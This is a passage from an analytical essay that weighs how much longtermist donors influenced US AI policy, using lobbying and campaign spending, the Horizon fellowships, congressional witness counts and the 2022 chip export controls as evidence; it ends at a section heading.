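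Moskovitz did have a financial interest in Anthropic, an American developer that could benefit from rules that keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity. The transfer stops him from profiting personally, but it gives the charity a financial interest in Anthropic.

Many other grantmakers may soon be in the same position. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Groups that scrutinize AI companies would then rely on donors whose wealth depends on those companies' share prices. That is a good reason to demand disclosure from donors and grantees, but it isn't evidence of who shaped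 the chip limits.

### Registered lobbying

Companies spend far more on registered lobbying than AI-safety groups do. The company figures below combine two Axios reports on quarterly spending, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The figure for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm comes from Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund — Lobbying Spend*, whose automated check could not confirm it against the original filing.

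| Organization | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | January–June 2026 | $13.1 million |
| Google | January–June 2026 | $6.5 million |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | More than $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | $2.2 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | All of 2025 | About $0.4 million |

Lobbying spending stayed high in the third quarter. Meta spent another $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, about 300 times what the Action Fund spent. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more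 than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Most worked for corporate interests.

The 300-to-1 ratio exaggerates the imbalance. A company's total covers everything it lobbies on, which for Meta includes child safety, privacy and encryption. Companies also want different things. Anthropic lobbied on its own defense contracts, but also on AI safety standards and export controls, where it often agrees with safety groups.

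Registered lobbying also excludes most of what longtermist-funded organizations do. US charities may do only limited lobbying, so their donors mostly pay for research, briefings and training. Open Philanthropy's funding for RAND and CSET averaged about $35 million a year in 2023 and 2024. Comparing that with $130 million of AI lobbying lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1. This understates the companies' advantage, because companies also pay for research and trade associations, and much of RAND's and CSET's work is unrelated to AI legislation. The companies' advantage in policy spending is probably between 4 to 1 and 300 to 1, a range too wide to support a strong conclusion.

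### The 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Early in 2026, the AI industry's super PACs seemed to have an overwhelming financial advantage. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that one network, Leading the Future, claimed to have $125 million, and that Meta planned to spend $65 million. Anthropic, which wanted stricter rules, planned to spend $20 million.

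*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reported that groups favoring AI safety rules had spent $44.4 million by early November, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's committees. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) had reported a similar $48 million from safety groups and individual donors in October. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety advocacy group, told POGO that month that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which was wrong for campaign spending.

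It would also be wrong to credit the whole $44.4 million to the movement. The table follows Gage's account of the main networks.

| Network | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost races for the Senate in South Carolina and the House in Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one House race in Florida |
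| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | Four named Democrats won; one of five named Republicans won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, a teachers' union and a professors' association | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors; a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead it | All six candidates it opposed lost |

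Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together object mainly to the power of AI companies, which unions and Democratic donors have their own reasons to oppose. Public First is closer to the movement's concerns, but its largest backer, Anthropic, is a company that AI rules would cover. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic in the AI industry's political giving, which it puts at more than $180 million, while Gage counts Anthropic's money on the safety side. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million, so any comparison of the two sides depends on which one that money is assigned to.

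Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that safety PACs "won big" and that the industry's fell flat. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that day, and most of the winners and losers in the table followed their parties, so the results do not show that safety money won these races. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. One of those Republicans was Scott Singer in Florida, and Leading the Future backed his Democratic opponent.

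Gage scores the two groups that attacked candidates at "11 for 11", but this counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. The national swing can easily explain the defeats of the nine Republicans among their ten targets, but not that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. That does not necessarily contradict Hashim, because people can call an issue important and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

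The networks also spent little on races where money could have changed the result. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis in The Intercept. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, writes that such committees give small sums to near-certain winners, partly to improve their win rates. A committee's share of victories is therefore weak evidence of its power.

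The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI bill, lost it to Micah Lasher in June. According to Bot Mutiny, the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $21.3 million for and against Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). If both figures are right, Public First spent about $13 million supporting him. Leading the Future gained little from the victory, because Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

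Campaign money can also affect policy without changing who wins, because politicians who fear attack ads may stay silent. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving because he feared Leading the Future would silence politicians in this way. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's committees less after the election, and to pass a stronger AI bill in early 2027 as a result. If he is right, donors like Eliosoff will have had some influence by reducing that fear. Their influence would be hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic landslide, which Hashim also expects to help the bill.

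### What the totals leave out

Most of this campaign money does not appear on foundations' grant pages. Eliosoff gave as an individual, as did researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds. Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and an advocacy nonprofit. Advocacy nonprofits can usually keep their donors' names private, so outsiders cannot calculate the full amount that longtermists give.

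AI company employees also have leverage that spending totals don't measure. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI staff protested against it. The industry's side thereby lost about 60 times as much money as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025.

Grant totals also don't reflect how much more influence a dollar could buy in 2019 than in 2026. When CSET opened, Washington had few specialists in AI policy. By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, and some of its former employees worked for Congress and the National Security Council. OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly any presence in Washington until a few years ago. Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. A donor starting today would have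 to pay much more for a position comparable to CSET's, because 3,500 lobbyists now work on AI policy.

### From money to influence

The best argument for inferring large influence from large grants is that the grants came early. When officials have few experts to call, a donor who pays for many of them can affect what advice the officials hear. But this argument depends on how scarce experts were and when the grants were made, and a grant total measures neither. Baumgartner found that resources poorly predict lobbying success, and Leading the Future's expensive year is a recent example. The grants show that CSET had the staff to advise the government and that RAND could take on AI work without a client. A critic still has to show that officials took the advice and would have chosen differently without it.

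Lobbies tend to spend most where they face the strongest opposition, so a rising lobbying budget can be a sign that the other side is gaining. That companies outspend safety groups therefore does not necessarily mean the groups are weak. POGO links the rise in AI lobbying to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline.

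Money also matters less when voters already agree with the side that spends less. In November, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. But a company that opposes a new law only has to stop the bill at one stage, while the bill's supporters have to get it through every stage. Being outspent probably hurts safety groups most in Congress, where a bill can die in committee without a vote. It matters less inside an agency or the White House, where a few officials can write a rule and one trusted adviser may be enough to influence them.

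## Witnesses, fellows and appointed officials

Donors pay for people as well as research, including through Horizon's fellowships. In 2021 Ben Buchanan of CSET joined the White House while Georgetown University kept him on its payroll. Other people from longtermist-funded organizations have testified to Congress or reviewed official reports. If the movement shaped policy, it probably did so partly through these people, so it matters how many there were, who chose them and how much freedom they had.

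### How outsiders pay for government staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow assignments of up to two years. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense procurement, an agency can extend an assignment by two more years, and the two employers negotiate who pays, so the outside employer may bear all, part or none of the cost.

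To qualify, a nonprofit must show that one of its principal functions is to offer services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used to certify these nonprofits and collect the assignment agreements. Since 1997, according to OPM, agencies have certified the nonprofits themselves and no longer have to submit the agreements. That probably makes it harder for outsiders to learn how many people donors have placed in the executive branch.

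Under archived federal guidance, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, non-federal employees on loan to an agency may supervise federal staff and are subject to conflict-of-interest laws. The guidance also discourages agencies from offering them permanent jobs and rules out using the program to change careers.

The Act does not seem to cover fellows on Capitol Hill, although press reports have said it does. The US Code's definition of "Federal agency" includes the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and a few similar bodies, but does not mention the offices of senators and representatives. Congress takes fellows under its own rules. The American Political Science Association says it has placed political scientists and journalists on congressional staffs since 1953. Reforming the Act would therefore affect people like Buchanan but probably not the fellows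 in Senate offices.

### Horizon's fellows

When *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* appeared in October 2023, the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35, its largest cohort, according to one of its job advertisements. That summer, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) put the number of fellows and alumni at more than 100.

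Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds the fellow for one or two years. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said he wanted people willing to stay in government on a public salary.

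Horizon has placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others went to the Defense Department, the Commerce Department, the White House, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Since there were 80 fellows and only fifteen congressional offices, most fellows probably worked elsewhere.

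Horizon's balance between the parties is unusual. APSA's *2025–2026 Congressional Fellowship Program Fellowship Placements* (2026) lists nine fellows in the House, eight of them working for Democrats. Placing fellows with both parties gives Horizon access whichever is in power and makes the fellows less likely to share one political agenda.

Some early placements were in offices that mattered for AI policy. In 2023 Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and his office would not tell Bordelon whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said that its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A fellow at the Senate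 Commerce Committee worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding, and the committee later hired that person full-time.

The jobs fellows take afterward may matter more than the fellowships. The Washington Examiner describes two fellows who worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls. Both received offers to stay in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, found that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service.

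Horizon selects people who already want careers in public service, so many of them might have found another way in. Founders Pledge's evaluation relied on interviews with fellows and people who knew the program, and it had no comparison group. Those fellows said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

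### The ethics objection and Horizon's reply

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, including by drafting bills or briefing lawmakers. Open Philanthropy had said on its web page that fellows would do both. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the money came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that looked independent.

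Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer anyone to a particular office, and that fellows hold a variety of views about those risks. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies.

The claim about screening is plausible but leaves out some history. In August 2022, while Open Philanthropy was still running the program, a document about the fellowship said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's page when Bordelon looked.

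Horizon could end up with many fellows who worry about AI even without screening applicants for that view. An effective altruism website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading "Global catastrophic risks", so people worried about such risks were especially likely to hear about it and apply. But a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are skeptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

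Horizon's financial independence is harder to defend. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. The Examiner reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million. Horizon spent less than that from 2022 through 2024, according to the tax data in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. A donor that important could influence Horizon's choices without giving any instructions. But the fellows answer to the offices that host them. To get a particular clause into a bill, a donor would need a sympathetic fellow, a host who assigned the fellow to that bill and a senior aide who accepted the text.

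Stretton's objection concerns a conflict of interest, so it holds even if no fellow ever changed a bill. The Examiner's best example of influence is Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill on chip exports while hosting a Horizon fellow. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to write it, so the example does not show that the fellow influenced the bill.

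### Ben Buchanan's appointment

Buchanan directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity when Matheny hired him for the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The Washington Examiner obtained the papers on the arrangement under the Freedom of Information Act and published its account in April 2026.

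Taxpayers paid Buchanan's salary, whereas donors pay the salaries of Horizon fellows. Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that people hired under the Act might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". Buchanan's pay could not have given donors that influence, but he was on leave from Georgetown, and an official in his position might hesitate to offend CSET's main donor. Nothing in the published account suggests that this affected what he did.

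Buchanan answered that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. Both points are fair, but they address only whether the appointment was legal, which nothing in the documents calls into question. Matheny's choice of someone he knew from CSET is more interesting. Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET had helped assemble a group of specialists, and one of them could hire another once in office. That is a plausible route to influence on policies such as the chip limits. How much it mattered depends on whom the White House would have hired otherwise and what that person would have done.

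### Other sponsored routes

These practices existed before the movement used them. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid people in the White House science office. One of them, Marc Aidinoff, later became the office's chief of staff. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded, so officials policed these arrangements to some extent.

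Schmidt also held public positions. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence while investing in AI companies, including a defense contractor. The commission called for much more federal spending on AI research and boasted on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills". Winters treats the boast as evidence of influence, but it deserves the same caution as a grantee's report to its donors. Winters's reading also deserves caution, because Winters was counsel at EPIC, a privacy group that had sued the commission over its secrecy. Schmidt's influence is still in some ways easier to check than Moskovitz's, because a commission publishes dated recommendations that a researcher can compare with later bills, while a fellow's advice to a senator usually stays private.

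Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as Schmidt. But the two donors wanted partly different things. Schmidt's commission pressed for faster development in competition with China, while Open Philanthropy worried most about catastrophic risks. If both had people in government, some of their influence may have canceled out.

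TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, is the closest comparison to Horizon. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in its sixteenth cohort, who advise on subjects that include AI and export controls. Fellows also move into permanent jobs. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists one who became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and another whom the House Foreign Affairs Committee hired to work on export controls for emerging technology. One of the Examiner's examples of Horizon's influence involves the same committee and subject, so an office that wants help with export controls can evidently get it from more than one program.

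When Bordelon asked about Horizon, Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson both cited TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which send scientists into government. These precedents show that sponsored staff are normal in Washington, but they do not rebut Stretton's argument, because Stretton's rule would apply to any sponsor with an interest in the fellow's work. The programs also have some contact with one another, as when fellows from Horizon and TechCongress attended the same launch event on Capitol Hill in January 2026.

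### Counting witnesses

Witnesses are easier to count than fellows' contributions because witness lists are public. Blumenthal's subcommittee on privacy and technology held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists all 21 witnesses with their employers. The table sorts the witnesses by employer and counts their ties to the movement in two ways.

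The narrow count includes only people who worked for a longtermist-funded organization. The broad count adds anyone from a company that received money from Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz, namely OpenAI and Anthropic. It also adds Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom Leach names as signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause.

| Employer | Witnesses | Narrow count | Broad count |
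|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 9 | 0 | 2 (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei) |
| University or research institute | 7 | 1 (Helen Toner of CSET) | 3 (Toner, Bengio, Russell) |
| News and media | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| State government | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Formerly at OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 (William Saunders) |
| Total | 21 | 1 (5%) | 6 (29%) |

The total rises sixfold although the facts are the same. Toner is a clear case, since she worked at CSET and had been secretary of Horizon's board in 2022, according to Siviq. Altman is a poor case because he spoke for his company, and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was tiny beside the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by 2023. Signing a letter shows agreement with one request but does not show who pays the signatory. But neither count tracks research grants to individual professors, which could move Bengio or Russell into the narrow column. Leach gives the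 two only as examples, so other witnesses may also have signed the letter.

The choice of hearings affects the count as much as the definition does. On September 19, 2023, the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight heard three witnesses on AI and national security, two of whom were Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET (*Advanced Technology*, 2023). A critic who cited only that hearing could say that longtermist-funded organizations supplied two-thirds of the witnesses. Adding it to the other six hearings brings the narrow count to 3 of 24, or about 13%, and the broad count to 8 of 24.

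A fair count would cover every hearing on AI. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset of 32,697 congressional hearings from 1997 to January 2024, including witness names. A researcher could match those names to grant records, though the dataset ends before the last of the Oversight hearings. The count would also need a baseline. If a third of Washington's AI specialists worked for longtermist-funded organizations, we would expect them to make up about a third of the witnesses even without special favor.

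Critics also found the movement's people at the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023. Bordelon reported that photographs from inside the September forum, which was closed to journalists and the public, show at least two Horizon fellows. They worked for Senators Rounds and Heinrich, who were leading the Senate's work on AI, so they had reason to be there regardless of who paid them. Deborah Raji, one of the network's sharpest critics, attended the same forum.

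### What the witnesses and senators said

Leach also studied the content of the six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, and grouped passages into themes. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and AI built by American companies advances American values. Leach argues that the technology industry supplied these ideas and that senators repeated them, often without the witnesses' caveats.

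If so, the industry had more success in these hearings than the people who wanted to slow AI down. At the second hearing, where Bengio and Russell testified, Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". He did accept part of the safety argument, that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. That would fit a pattern in which advocates persuade politicians that a problem is serious but don't persuade them to adopt the proposed remedy.

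Leach's evidence that the ideas came from industry is weaker. The study gives examples of each theme but doesn't report how often witnesses from different groups expressed it. Leach also quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from that testimony. Both were probably repeating a common phrase.

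Leach's count of industry participants is also uncertain. The text gives ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 people. By the appendix's labels, eight of them belonged only to the technology industry, or 13 if people with mixed or former ties are included. Amodei, Saunders and Toner appear in both the larger industry count and the broad longtermist count, so critics could cite them as evidence of either industry capture or longtermist capture.

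### Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report

Advisory lists produce similar results. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, lists 30 civil society bodies and 18 companies as reviewers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They include GovAI and RAND, both grantees of Open Philanthropy, so the narrow count is at least 2 of 48, or 4%. A broad count could add OpenAI, Anthropic and four groups whose names suggest a shared cause: SaferAI, AI Safety Asia, Good Ancestors Policy and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. That would make 8 of 48, or 17%. Some of those four probably take money from longtermist donors, which would raise the narrow count.

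Reviewers had little formal power. The writers considered their comments and used them "where appropriate", but had full discretion over the content, so the writers' affiliations matter more. The writers included people from GovAI, SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but also Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who is skeptical of many forecasts about superintelligence. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated a separate panel of advisers.

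The previous edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped them as separate subjects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Raji and other critics feared this kind of shift in Washington. Bengio and colleagues write that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to complement a new United Nations panel. Finding out who asked for the change, and when, would reveal more about influence than counting the reviewers.

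### Why presence is weak evidence

Committee chairs invite witnesses who suit their purposes. Hiray and colleagues describe hearings as tools that both parties use to advance their agendas. Blumenthal was developing a licensing plan, so he had good reason to invite Altman, who supported licensing. Even a strong reaction to testimony may not show that it changed a legislator's view. Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which implies that he was frightened before they spoke.

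Offices also seek out fellows. Zwetsloot accepted a comparison between Horizon and a dating app, because the program introduces people who already share an interest. An office that plans to write an AI bill has more use for an AI fellow than one that doesn't, so offices with fellows can write many more AI bills than other offices even if the fellows have no effect.

Fellows can appear to make congressional offices more likely to introduce an AI bill even if they change nothing, because offices already planning a bill may be more likely to get a fellow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 offices plan an AI bill and will introduce it with or without a fellow, while the other 80 will not introduce one in either case. Ten of the 20 get a fellow, as do five of the 80. Ten of the 15 offices with fellows (67%) then introduce a bill, compared with ten of the 85 without (12%), so the rate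 is more than five times as high in offices with fellows.

### A study that could test the effect

A better study would compare offices that received a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one, since both groups would have an interest in technology. The groups could still differ, because fellows choose among hosts and may prefer ambitious offices that were about to act anyway. Horizon could remove most of that problem by choosing at random when a fellow liked two offices equally, and adding the office not chosen to the comparison group.

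Researchers would then record each office's bills, letters and questions at hearings before and after the placement. People who did not know which offices had fellows would classify them by subject. The estimated effect is the change in offices with fellows minus the change in the others:

effect = (after − before, with a fellow) − (after − before, without)

If offices with fellows went from one AI measure a year to four, and offices without them went from one to three, the fellows' effect would be one extra measure a year. The other two added measures would reflect the general rise of AI as an issue.

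Comparing Horizon with TechCongress would also help separate the effect of fellows' expertise from the effect of their ideas. Any competent technologist might lead an office to do more on AI, but Horizon's critics claim more specifically that its fellows turn attention toward catastrophic risks and away from existing harms. If offices with TechCongress fellows changed their priorities in the same way, the critics would probably be wrong about what makes Horizon different.

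The small number of placements is a serious obstacle. Suppose researchers had 15 offices in each group, and that 30% of offices without a fellow and 60% of those with one introduced a bill on catastrophic AI risk. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 15 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 15) ≈ 0.17

The difference of 30 percentage points is only about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2, so the study could fail to detect an effect even if the fellows doubled the rate. With 60 offices in each group, the same difference would be about 3.5 standard errors. Getting that many offices would take several more years of placements, or a pooled study of several fellowship programs.

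No such comparison is possible for a White House appointee like Buchanan, because there is no similar White House without him to compare against. Evidence about his effect has to come from process tracing of the decisions he worked on.

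## The 2022 US limits on chip exports to China

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from much of the equipment needed to make them. Several officials who designed the policy, including Ben Buchanan, had come from CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a 2023 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, called longtermists "key players" in the decision. A 2024 follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, said the bans gave "every indication of being carefully directed".

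Two later histories, both based on interviews with officials, make it possible to test this. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people who had served under Biden or Trump. Chivvis (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China strategy, covers the same decisions.

### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the rule. It required companies to get a license to sell China high-performance chips, computers containing them, or advanced chipmaking equipment, and BIS would refuse applications by default. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also lists restrictions on supplies for supercomputers and semiconductor production.

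The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips, so a ban on goods shipped from the United States would have achieved little. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made anywhere with American technology. Officials had already told Nvidia privately on August 26 that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

Analysts disagreed about which part of the rule mattered more. In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Sheehan (2022) read it mainly as an attempt to "fatally undermine" China's ability to manufacture semiconductors. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would not sell China AI chips at all.

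### Controls before Biden

The United States had denied technology to rivals before. During the Cold War, it and its partners ran a joint committee, CoCom, to keep advanced military technology from the Warsaw Pact, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts. The first Trump administration revived the approach against individual Chinese companies.

In 2019 the Trump administration put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, so American firms needed a license to supply it. This had little effect, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed that gap by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which stopped TSMC from making chips for it. The administration also added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML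 from selling China its most advanced machines. Only ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits.

By then Washington was openly debating how much further to go. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020) sorted the participants into those who wanted no restrictions on chipmaking equipment, those who wanted a balance and those who wanted to separate the US and Chinese technology industries. Seven months before the October rule, the think tank ICAS (2022) reported that Trump's last 18 months had brought a "veritable blizzard" of measures against Chinese access to technology, notably chips and chipmaking equipment. It found far more continuity than change under Biden.

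### What CSET and the commission proposed

In April 2020, Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn, who had worked at an Oxford institute concerned with existential risk, made a detailed case for controls in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Equipment accounts for up to 80% of the cost of a chip factory. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold more than 90% of that equipment, and China produced about 2%. Khan and Flynn argued that if the three governments blocked these sales, China could not build or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. They estimated that its share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when weighted for chip quality.

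But they wanted China to keep depending on imported chips, so that democracies could refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies. They argued that everyone else in China should still be able to buy chips for peaceful commercial purposes, because otherwise Chinese factories would replace the imports.

Other CSET publications had the same aim. In an early brief, CSET recommended joint controls on photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and expected them to leave China dependent on imported chips for high-end AI. A later report, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, still recommended "maintaining China's advanced chip dependence". Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, also asked for controls on equipment when he testified to the House Budget Committee in September 2020.

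The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, also recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips. Matheny was a member, so the commission was not a fully separate source of the idea. Chris McGuire, its research director on loan from the State Department, told The Wire China that the group had noticed a chokepoint in the supply chain and that "the Trump administration demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it.

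Other Washington think tanks were studying the same question. For instance, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) appeared in the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper and used semiconductors as its main example in arguing for a new approach to technology exports.

### From the think tank to the White House

Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 in a post spanning the National Security Council (NSC) and the science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Buchanan, Khan and McGuire joined as well. According to The Wire China, members of this group were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the transition, before Biden took office. Their plan later grew to cover AI chips, which The Wire China calls a "critical extension".

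In Chivvis's account, Chhabra's directorate had settled its approach by the summer of 2021 in a strategy paper, which the NSC's committee of cabinet-level officials approved. A first plan for the controls was ready by late 2021. Publishing them took most of another year because the departments, though they agreed that some controls were necessary, disagreed about how far they should go.

The Treasury objected most strongly to the plan. Its officials thought China would catch up regardless, and the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way, and chipmakers lobbied hard against the plan. The Pentagon and the departments of State and Energy supported the NSC. Biden sided with the NSC, though he told his staff to keep the controls narrow.

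Events in Taiwan then affected the timing. China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022 with large military exercises, and one official told Chivvis that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a chip Nvidia was about to produce in volume.

The argument with Commerce resumed over the rule's first revision. Nvidia had responded to the rule by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell just below its thresholds. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia keep selling something "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the White House and the three other departments refused. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of both chips to China. Raimondo did support other parts of the revision, including its extension to Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

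### The case for strong influence

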